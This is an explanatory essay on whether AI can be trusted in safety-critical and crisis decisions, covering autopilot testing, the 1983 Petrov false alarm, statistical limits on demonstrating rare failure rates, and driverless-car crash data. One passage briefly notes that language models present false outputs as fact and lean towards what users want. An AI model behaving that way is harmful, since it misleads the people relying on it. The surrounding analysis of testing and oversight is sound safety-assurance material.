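# When AI may be used in safety-critical and crisis decisions: testability, rare failures and human oversight

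## Why testability matters for high-stakes decisions

Governments, companies and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI), or are considering it, for decisions in which a mistake can kill people or bring down a banking system. Some of these tasks recur thousands of times a day under conditions that engineers understand well, while others come once in a generation and never in the same form twice. One proposed rule is that people may rely on AI for the recurring tasks, where testers can measure how often it fails, and should not rely on it for the rare ones, where they cannot. For example, an autopilot's ability to hold altitude is easy to test, but an officer's task of judging whether a missile warning is real is very hard to test.

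### An autopilot and a missile warning

A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handbook for pilots describes an autopilot as a set of servo actuators, which move the aircraft's controls, and the circuits that make them move by the right amount. When the pilot selects altitude hold, the target becomes the barometric altitude (height inferred from air pressure) at that moment, according to a US Army aircraft manual, *TM 1-1510-223-10*. A feedback loop then keeps the aircraft at that altitude. A US Navy training text, *Stability Augmentation Mode*, describes the general scheme, in which sensors register an error, an actuator moves a control surface, and the aircraft's response cancels the error. Although the task is simple, failures can be dangerous. An FAA notice (2022) on incidents involving pilots and autopilots recounts how a large aeroplane in cruise went into a steep bank, lost nearly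 10,000 feet and approached supersonic speed before the pilots recovered.

Testers can check altitude hold extensively because the right answer is a number that a second instrument gives at once. They can engage the function at many weights and speeds, in calm air and in turbulence, on a bench, in a simulator and in flight. They can also disconnect a sensor on purpose, and they can count how often the aircraft strays too far from its target altitude. But no test programme covers every combination of fault and weather, and some failures are so rare that they don't occur during the trials.

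*What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) recounts how a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alert false because an attack with only five missiles seemed unlikely and because he knew the system was new. Engineers can usefully test parts of this process. They can feed recorded sunlight and cloud into the satellite software, replay the tracks of test launches, or time how long an officer takes to read the screen.

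None of that applies to the judgement Petrov made. Testing how well an officer, or an AI in the same role, tells real attacks from false alarms requires examples of both, and there are no real nuclear missile attacks to use. Petrov's reasoning also depended on what each superpower expected of the other in 1983, which a test would leave out even if it reproduced the sensor data perfectly. Messmer gives this dependence on the history and strategic culture of the states involved as one reason AI cannot handle a nuclear crisis.

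### The basic terms

A system or decision is *safety-critical* when its failure can kill, injure or cause damage on a comparable scale. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, uses nearly the same definition, and its examples include reactor controls, train brakes and ventilators. A collapse of the banking system also counts under the definition used here, because it can cost trillions of dollars even though it injures nobody directly.

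A *crisis decision* is a rare, high-stakes choice that someone must make under time pressure, with incomplete information and few close precedents. Petrov faced one, as does a finance minister who has a weekend to decide whether to rescue a bank. The economists Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, put the frequency of systemic financial crises in a typical OECD country at one year in 43, so thirty years of a central bank's records may well contain none. A crisis decision can also be safety-critical, as with the missile warning, whereas holding altitude is only safety-critical.

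A system's *failure rate* is how often it fails dangerously, and the figure means little without its unit, such as per hour of operation, per mile or per decision. The National Academies committee, for example, compares the best accuracy it cites for image recognition, 97.0 per cent on a standard collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The first error rate is thirty million times the second, but the two are only loosely comparable, because the first counts mislabelled photographs, many of them harmless, and the committee gives no unit for the second. The committee's practical conclusion still holds. Better learning alone will not close a gap that large, so engineers have to build safeguards around the learned component, such as radar that still works when the camera fails.

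A system's *operating envelope* is the stated range of conditions for which its designers built it and a regulator approved it. *Representative tests* expose the system to the conditions it will meet in use, in the same proportions, and only they give a direct estimate of its failure rate in use. A thousand flights in calm air are not representative of a year of airline service, and neither are a thousand flights through thunderstorms, although the thunderstorm flights may be a better way to find faults.

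*Ground truth* is the independently known correct answer against which a tester can score an output. For altitude, it is another instrument's reading, and for a photograph, it is the label that a person attached. For a missile warning, it becomes known when missiles arrive or fail to arrive. For a bank rescue, it may never be known, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rescue.

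The last term is *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained or tested and those in which it is used. The National Academies committee warns that a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. It adds that coverage is hard to define for camera or radar data, because every input lies far from every other, and that it is difficult to determine with existing methods whether a new input falls within it. Messmer expects this problem in nuclear use. Little data from nuclear crises exists, so developers would have to train a system on data from peacetime or other kinds of crises, and it might miss or misread important signals.

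### What counts as AI

In this debate, "AI" covers at least three technologies: conventional control software, trained neural networks and general-purpose language models. Evidence about one does not automatically apply to another.

In conventional control software, engineers write the rules. Definitions differ on whether this software counts as AI. Danielsson and Uthemann define AI as any algorithm that does a task a human would otherwise do, which includes every autopilot. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that runs only on rules written by people to automate operations. A classic altitude hold would probably fall outside the Commission's definition, though the Commission wants each system assessed separately.

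How a technology can be tested matters more than what it is called. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that conventional aviation assurance assumes a designer can account for every aspect of the design. Engineers start with requirements for the whole aircraft, derive requirements for each system and then each component, and can trace every part of the result back to those requirements. Tests are therefore one of several kinds of evidence that the aircraft is safe.

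A neural network breaks that chain because its developers do not write the rules. A training procedure adjusts thousands to billions of numerical weights until the network makes few errors on a set of examples, and no engineer can trace an individual weight to a requirement. In effect, the training examples replace the specification. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies this shift from requirements to data as the reason existing standards such as DO-178, which governs airborne software, are insufficient for AI. Assessors can learn less from inspecting the design, so they have to rely more on tests. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Test results for learned AI still apply to the version in service, but learning AI may soon differ from the version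 that was tested.

General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, are also neural networks, but developers train them on enormous amounts of text and people use them for almost anything. The National Academies committee considers this breadth useful but also a safety problem, because it makes the range of operating conditions harder to define. Testers cannot choose representative trials without knowing that range. The committee also lists false outputs presented as fact and answers that lean towards what the user seems to want, and at the end of 2024 it judged that the performance of these models fell short of safety standards. Later models may well make fewer such errors, but greater capability does not by itself make the range of operating conditions better defined.

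Much of the autopilot's good record therefore belongs to conventional software. Danielsson and Uthemann, describing how people come to trust machines, list computers that land aeroplanes alongside computers that drive cars. This is a plausible account of how trust spreads, but it would be poor evidence of reliability, because years of landings under control laws written by engineers give a tester almost no information about a neural network, and even less about how a language model would interpret a missile alert. The distinction between conventional software and machine learning is not absolute, since the FAA notes that the latest standard for airborne collision avoidance, ACAS X, uses risk models developed through machine learning, but a general appeal to "the autopilot" ignores the distinction.

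### Supplying information, recommending and acting

AI can play three roles in a decision. It can supply information, such as the track of an object in a satellite image. It can recommend an option, such as treating an alert as false. Or it can act, by passing the alert up the chain of command or firing an interceptor without waiting for anyone. When AI only informs or recommends, a person formally decides, and the arrangement is usually called *decision support*.

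Users need more evidence that an AI system is reliable as its role moves from informing to recommending to acting, because fewer checks remain between an error and the harm. If the system gives wrong information, the person using it may have other sources that reveal the mistake. A wrong recommendation is harder to catch because it has already pushed the person toward one option. If the system takes a wrong action on its own, no person reviews it first, so only a separate safeguard can prevent the harm.

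European aviation regulators already work on roughly this basis. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) grades AI by its relation to the human user. Level 0 systems process information with no link to a decision, Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems decide or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems do so with little or no human intervention in real time. Guidance that EASA (2026) released for comment in June extends to Level 3 operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA wants the effort spent on assurance to match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does need qualification if people use those outputs unverified in a safety-related activity.

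An AI system that is officially advisory can still make the decision in practice. The European Commission treats a recommendation as a decision once it takes effect automatically. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that a purely advisory role can last. They argue that as authorities come to depend on one system for advice, they may have no alternative to accepting it, and AI becomes the decision-maker "whether we want it or not". This is a prediction rather than a finding, but if it is right, the standard of evidence should depend on how freely people can refuse the advice, rather than on the system's official role.

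### The argument in four steps

The case against AI in crisis decisions runs as follows.

1. Relying on a system in a high-stakes decision requires evidence that its dangerous failures are rare enough.
2. Such evidence comes from many representative trials, from checking each output before use, or from a verified limit on what the system can do.
3. Crisis decisions offer little of any of these.
4. So people should not rely on AI to make them.

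What counts as "rare enough" in (1) depends on the severity of the harm and the setting. The National Academies committee defines risk by the frequency and severity of a harm together, and calls a system safe when its risk is below what society tolerates in that setting. More severe harms therefore have to be rarer, and military and commercial aircraft of the same model may face different limits.

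The sources of evidence in (2) are alternatives. Altitude hold is approved partly through trials. A tool under EASA's exemption relies on checks, because a wrong output does no harm if someone catches it before use. A verified limit is often a *runtime monitor*, a simpler mechanism that engineers verify separately and that overrides the main system at a set boundary. For example, a monitor could stop an aircraft from pitching past a certain angle, whatever a neural network commanded. A monitor only works if someone can state in advance which actions are not allowed.

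The argument depends mostly on premise (3). In the missile-warning case, the record contains no real attacks, and nobody can check the verdict before the time to use it has passed. A limit is also hard to set, because ignoring a real attack and responding to a false one are both catastrophic, so a monitor has no obviously safe state to fall back on. In finance, the limits themselves change. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that governments in a severe crisis often change or suspend laws that prevent a rescue, so a rule fixed beforehand might block the measure the crisis requires.

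The conclusion is about what people can justify, not how well AI would perform. Even if a system were superb at judging missile warnings, the argument would hold, because nobody could know that it was. The conclusion also applies only to making the decision and does not rule out lesser roles for AI. Messmer draws the line in about the same place. She supports keeping AI out of launch decisions but sees a real gain if AI in early warning gives leaders more time to think. Danielsson and Uthemann supply much of the material for (3) in finance but do not endorse (4), since they expect AI to spread through the financial authorities whether or not the authorities prefer to go slowly.

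Each step faces a serious objection.

- Against (1): the people who now make crisis decisions have no measured failure rate either, so a demand for evidence that falls on AI alone could exclude the better of two untested judges.
- Against (2): a person who reviews the output can catch the errors, which might make the pair safe enough without any proof about the machine on its own.
- Against (3): simulated crises, run by the thousand, may supply the trials that history does not.
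- Against (4): a crisis decision has parts, and some of them, such as recognising a rocket plume in a satellite image, may be open to ordinary testing even if the final judgement is not.

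## What failure-free tests can show about rare failures

A short calculation gives the number of failure-free trials needed to rule out a given failure rate. Testers can easily run enough trials to rule out modest failure rates. Showing that a system meets the failure rates required in aviation would take hundreds of thousands of years of testing, and the record of crises is too short to rule out much.

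### The 3/p rule

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. The system passes a single trial with probability 1 − p, so it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who has just watched n clean trials wants to know how large p could be before such a run would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5 per cent, the tester has to solve

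(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n is about 3/p.

Claiming a failure rate below p requires about 3/p trials without a failure. After n trials without a failure, one can only claim that the rate is below about 3/n. This is the 95 per cent *confidence bound*, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results. It does not estimate how often the system fails, since a system that never fails would produce the same results.

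For 99 per cent confidence, the failure-free testing required rises from 3/p to 4.6/p. A table in IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, uses the same two multipliers in all but one entry, as reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). A single failure during the test raises the 95 per cent requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p. If engineers then repair the fault, they have a new system with no test record.

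If the target is at most one failure in 10,000 trials, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A computer running one test a second can finish them in a little over eight hours.

Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. Supporting a claim that a system meets this target through testing alone takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. That is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system, or 342 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

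The United States has 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that their death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A commercial fleet of 3,000 cars, each covering 100 miles a day, would take about two and a half years. Commercial service can therefore reach the target even though a test programme can't, but members of the public would be sharing the road with the cars while the evidence was being gathered.

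Suppose an AI system has faced 20 crises and handled every one correctly. The approximation is slightly off with so few trials, but the exact solution is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 0.139. A perfect record over 20 crises is thus compatible with a failure probability of up to about 14 per cent, or one crisis in seven. At the frequency Danielsson and Uthemann give for financial crises, a typical OECD country would take 860 years to have 20 of them.

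Some engineers deny that software has a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor, who work in software safety, point out that programs do not corrode or wear out, and that a program is simply right or wrong. Butler and Finelli give the standard reply in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Although the program is fixed, it receives unpredictable inputs from its surroundings, so nobody knows when it will next get one wrong. That reply seems right to the extent that the inputs behave like draws from a stable source, which they don't in most of Daniels and Tudor's counterexamples.

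### Waiting for the first failure

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, began with *black-box testing*, in which testers feed a program inputs and check its outputs without looking inside. Their example is a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure if they ran ten copies, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

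The same paper contains a more hopeful calculation for systems that act rarely. Suppose each test takes a tenth of a second and the permitted risk of failure per mission stays the same. A system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. One that receives an input every hour needs about 32 years, and one that receives an input every month needs only 16 days, because with fewer inputs per mission, each can be allowed a higher chance of failure. Butler and Finelli thought this was little help to their own field, since a flight control system needs about ten inputs a second and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. But it matters for crises, because a decision that comes once a decade can still be tested if someone can produce thousands of realistic trials and mark the answers.

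Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion about black-box testing with a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some period without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of lasting for the same period again. After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should put the chance of failure in the next ten hours at about 1 in 100. Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody is really so ignorant, but representing ignorance differently would not close the gap of several orders of magnitude between this result and ultra-high dependability.

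### Debugging and duplicate programs

Developers usually repair the faults they find during testing and then continue testing. A *reliability growth model* uses the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the repaired program has become. This appears to reduce the amount of testing needed, because the model can predict a higher reliability than the tests have demonstrated.

Butler and Finelli tried it on published data for six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. Even if that pace continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time needed to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

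Faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, so developers remove them first and the ones that remain are ever rarer. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures gives confidence that it hasn't.

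The other hope was redundancy, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million executions, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion. At one execution per second, that is roughly one system failure in 100 million hours, and testers could support that estimate with a few million trials of each version. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate, the chance of failure in any one hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

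Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini give another reason, which applies even if the teams writing the versions share nothing. Some inputs are harder than others, and one version's failure on an input is evidence that the input is hard, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several safeguards fail together because of a shared weakness.

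Finding no joint failures in testing also does not establish that versions fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who took that as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

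Redundancy still improves reliability. Daniels and Tudor cite Hatton's reanalysis of Knight and Leveson's data, which found that a system taking a vote among three versions was five to nine times as reliable as a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been several hundred at the failure rates in that experiment. Neural networks trained on overlapping data probably also tend to fail on the same inputs, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it would be if their failures were independent.

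### Where the practical limit lies

In *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009), the computer scientist John Rushby puts the limit of feasible testing at about 1 failure in 10,000 demands, and only if testers select inputs with exactly the probabilities that occur in real operation. He notes that assessors have tested a nuclear reactor's protection system this way. British nuclear guidance, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, used the same figure as the lowest failure probability per demand that anyone could assume for safety-critical software.

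It is a rule of thumb, not a theorem. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a reassessment subtitled "20 years on", Littlewood and Strigini objected to being credited with a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. Faster computers had since moved it by letting developers run very long tests on emulated hardware. Once trials became cheap, other doubts mattered more, such as whether the test equipment was trustworthy and whether the mechanism for marking answers worked correctly.

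They judged the basic message still valid and found that some requirements had become harder to meet. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, while the limit for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier was once in 10 million. They saw no matching progress in the ability to check such claims.

### Four assumptions that AI strains

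The 3/p rule holds only if the trials are representative and independent, the system does not change, and the ground truth is known. Any of these conditions can fail for conventional software, but they fail more easily for neural networks and language models.

Representative trials are hard to run because the conditions of use change. A driving network with a failure-free summer record has been tested in less rain, glare and darkness than it will encounter in winter, so the bound on its failure rate does not carry over. Even a change to safer conditions makes the record weaker evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that moves from winter to summer in the same city, with its software fixed. In their worked example, adverse scenarios fall from 14 to 9 per cent of driving, and the assessor is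 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones. For a language model, the mix of requests can change within days of a release.

The independence assumption fails when many trials repeat nearly the same situation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a learned monitor that repeatedly decides whether a driverless car should continue or brake. The paper's illustrative log contains six consecutive decisions made as the car's distance from an object falls from 24.6 to 20.9 metres. A network that misreads the object in one decision may well misread it in the next, so 50,000 logged decisions could contain far fewer independent trials. Salako and Muhammad accept that independence is "only approximate, at best"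 here.

Failure-free runs can also mislead when a program's memory carries over from one run to the next. Daniels and Tudor describe a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run. Applying the 3/p rule to the 65,535 clean runs before it would put the upper bound on the failure probability at about 1 in 22,000, but the next run is certain to fail. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. Similarly, a language model's earlier exchanges with a user affect its later answers, so testing it in a million short conversations provides little evidence of how it will behave late in a very long one.

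Frequent updates break the third assumption. Daniels and Tudor say that any change to the software restarts the count, unless someone can justify keeping the old results. A developer who retrains a language model every month would have to repeat the 30,000 trials for a 1-in-10,000 claim each time. That is feasible if a computer can mark the answers, but very expensive if a doctor or an intelligence analyst has to. The driverless fleet would have to use the same software for the two and a half years it needs to cover 275 million miles, or its operator would have to argue that each new version was no worse than the last.

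A system's own actions can hide whether its decision was correct. If the monitor in Salako and Muhammad's example brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to work out what would have happened if the car had continued, and the answer depends on their model of other drivers. Salako and Muhammad find that a log that records failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

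With language models, developers often use a second model to mark the answers of the first. If the marker catches only a fraction d of the failures, the bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). For example, if the marker misses half the failures, 30,000 trials with no detected failures support a bound of 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the marker misses failures at random. The problem is worse if the first model makes a kind of error that the marker never detects, because running more trials will not reveal it.

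### What prior evidence can add

Bayesian inference lets assessors combine test results with other evidence, such as how similar systems have performed. They start with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it as results come in. This gives them the probability that the failure rate is below some level, which a classical confidence bound does not give. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies both approaches to driverless cars and stresses that the two kinds of "confidence" have radically different meanings.

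A complete prior is hard to justify. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor specifies only some features of the prior, such as 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The method then gives the most pessimistic conclusion that any prior with those features allows.

A prior needs evidence of its own, though, so it can't replace evidence. Littlewood and Strigini imagine an assessor who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. The assessor would have to believe almost the same thing before the test began, with a prior probability of about 46 per cent or more in their examples. Past success with a development method doesn't help much either. If the method has worked in all n earlier projects and the assessor started from ignorance, the probability that it works next time is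 (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still about an 8 per cent chance that the eleventh falls short.

For conventional software, the strongest prior evidence is about whether the program contains any faults at all. Rushby develops an idea of Littlewood's called the *probability of perfection*. A perfect program never fails, so the chance that a program fails on a given demand cannot exceed the chance that it is imperfect. The idea is most useful for a simple runtime monitor that guards a complex system, because assessors can multiply the main system's failure probability by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and the monitor is 99 per cent likely to be perfect, the two together would fail about once in a million demands.

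A trained network cannot replace the monitor in that calculation, because hardly anyone would give it a serious chance of being perfect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) likewise assumes that driverless-car software has a failure rate above zero, because such software has already caused deaths, and makes "safe enough" the goal.

The slides *Indefeasible Assurance* (Rushby) use the same reasoning to explain how aircraft can enter service without a billion hours of testing. If assessors are more than 90 per cent confident that the software has no faults, a failure-free record supports useful predictions for a period up to ten times as long. Flight tests support predictions for the first six months of service, when only a few aircraft are flying. Those six months then support predictions for the next six with a larger fleet, and the airline can ground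 the aircraft if something goes wrong. Rushby credits this account to Strigini and Povyakalo. It depends on the assessors' initial confidence, and also on starting with a small fleet, flying often and being able to ground the aircraft.

### Backup claims

Even a carefully argued safety claim may be wrong, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, calculate what that possibility does to the numbers. Suppose assessors are 99 per cent sure that a system fails at most once in a billion demands, and believe that if they are wrong it fails at most once in 1,000. The worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is then

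0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/100,000

The second term accounts for nearly all of the result, so the result would not noticeably change if engineers tightened the main claim to one in a trillion with the same 99 per cent confidence.

*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) uses the example of a new airliner. If 90 per cent of certified models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10 per cent have one in every 100, a passenger on a brand-new model faces a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000. Strigini proposes adding a *backup claim*, a weaker claim that rests on separate facts and would still hold if the main claim were false. If engineers could show that even a bad model has an accident at most once in 10,000 flights, the passenger's risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000. Safety analyses often contain the material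 for backup claims, and Strigini thinks regulators are right to want them, although they would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain. For an AI system, a runtime monitor could support a backup claim, provided that the evidence for the monitor does not depend on the claim about the network.

Backup claims help most at the start of a system's life, and Strigini notes that they eventually stop helping. Once a system has completed many clean missions, its record already rules out the high failure rates that the backup claim guarded against. A backup claim of 1 in 10,000 adds little after roughly 10,000 clean missions. After that, only more operation lowers the bound, and only slowly. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an assessor who is 80 per cent confident in a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Allowing for the other 20 per cent, the assessor needs 1,000 accident-free missions before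 believing even a bound of 1 in 10,000.

The same method shows how much a prior would have to contribute in a crisis. An assessor who starts from ignorance and sees 20 crises handled correctly should put the chance of failure in the next one at 1 in 22, or about 4.5 per cent. After the same 20 crises, an assessor who was 80 per cent sure beforehand that the system practically never fails could put the chance at about 0.4 per cent at most. The whole improvement comes from the initial 80 per cent, which the assessor would have to justify with evidence from outside crises.

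## Tasks that can be tested: autopilots, driverless cars and chip design

Trials, checks on each output or verified limits can justify relying on a system, depending on the task. The public case for driverless cars relies mostly on counting crashes over many miles, chip designers rely on checking each output, and some designs for neural networks in aircraft rely on a verified limit. An autopilot uses all three to some extent, and it also has an advantage over learned systems because people wrote its control laws and other people can inspect them.

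### Autopilots

Justifying an autopilot begins long before testing. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) sets out the traditional procedure in eight steps.

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, and the sensors with their typical faults.
2. State what the system must do, such as hold altitude within a given range.
3. List the hazards, such as the nose suddenly pitching down.
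4. Write safety requirements that say how rare each hazard has to be. In a civil aircraft, no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Check that these requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the specification and the finished system meet the safety requirements.
8. Argue, in a document called an assurance case, that all this is enough to put the aircraft into service.

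A later step can send engineers back to an earlier one. If they add a fire-suppression system to the electronics bay, for instance, they have to consider what happens when that system fails. The early steps set the autopilot's operating envelope, which is the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres approved for it. The FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and approves software only as part of a particular aircraft.

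DO-178C, the current version of the airborne software standard, covers much of steps 6 and 7. It grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. At the higher levels, developers link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and must explain any code that no requirement calls for.

They also measure how thoroughly the tests have exercised the code. Suppose an autopilot may engage only when ten conditions all hold. Testing every combination would take 1,024 tests. The coverage rule for Level A instead requires tests that show each condition changing the result on its own, and 11 tests can do that. All this work gives assessors grounds to believe that the code meets its requirements, but it does not produce a failure rate for the software.

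Testers then connect the real flight computer to a simulated aircraft and simulate faults. Pilots use a simulator to practise failures that are too dangerous to try in the air, and flight tests check that the real aircraft behaves as the simulation predicted. If the autopilot reaches its limits in service, or its sensors disagree, it disconnects, sounds a warning and leaves the crew in control. This fallback depends on the crew being able to fly with whatever information remains.

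The pilots of Air France Flight 447 failed to regain control of their aircraft after the autopilot disconnected. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three so that it could tolerate losing one, but the same ice could block several at once, which is known as a common-cause failure. The autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. Correct airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but by then one of the pilots had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and stalled. According to the final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the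 autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In two crashes that killed 346 people, in October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS worked as specified but received false readings and pushed the nose down repeatedly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later found that Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would respond to unwanted nose-down commands, but had not simulated the sensor fault that caused those commands and also set off several other cockpit alerts.

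Bloomfield and Rushby call the MCAS crashes a typical, if egregious, example of failure at step 5. They also claim that failures of verification, step 7, have caused no accidents in modern aircraft, even though the usual verification methods are fairly elementary. The claim is sweeping, but it fits both cases. Flight 447 also involved a gap in the requirements, because the icing standards for pitot tubes had not properly covered the ice crystals that occur at cruising altitude.

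This record comes mostly from conventional software, so it cannot be used as evidence for a neural network in the same role. The network's designers could also still overlook a sensor fault.

### Driverless cars

A driverless car needs neural networks to recognise what is in its camera images, and nobody can trace those networks back to written requirements. Most of the public evidence about its safety comes from counting crashes. Analysts choose a type of crash, compare the driverless fleet's rate per million miles with an estimated rate for human drivers on similar roads, and test whether chance could explain the difference.

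Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes a comparison of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

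The human figures come from police crash reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. It also adjusts the human rate for injury crashes upwards, because police never receive reports of an estimated 32 per cent of these crashes, but it does not adjust the other two rows. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it shows that the cars improve on current driving, which is what Waymo set out to test, but not that they are safer than a sober and attentive driver.

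The last row of the table depends on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 crashes against an expected 58. The upper 95 per cent limit on a count of 3 is just under 9, which would still be a reduction of about 85 per cent. The data therefore show that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and very probably fewer serious-injury crashes, on the streets where they drive.

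These results do not show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. Even with no deaths, Waymo would only just be reaching the 275 million miles that RAND calculated were needed. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The national rate is a rough guide because it includes freeways and rural roads.

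Waymo has offered simulation as a substitute for evidence from the road. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than the road record, because the company ran the simulations itself and had to assume how other road users would react.

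The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found smaller but still large reductions. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers. Companies had to report even minor scrapes to the federal government, while human drivers often reported nothing, so the researchers read each report and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22 per cent of 736. On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, with 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

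*Rise of the machines*, the paper that reports the IIHS study in full, found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 per cent less often than cars driven by humans, although some people suspect that driverless cars brake oddly and get hit from behind. The IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the result is weak evidence about driverless cars in general.

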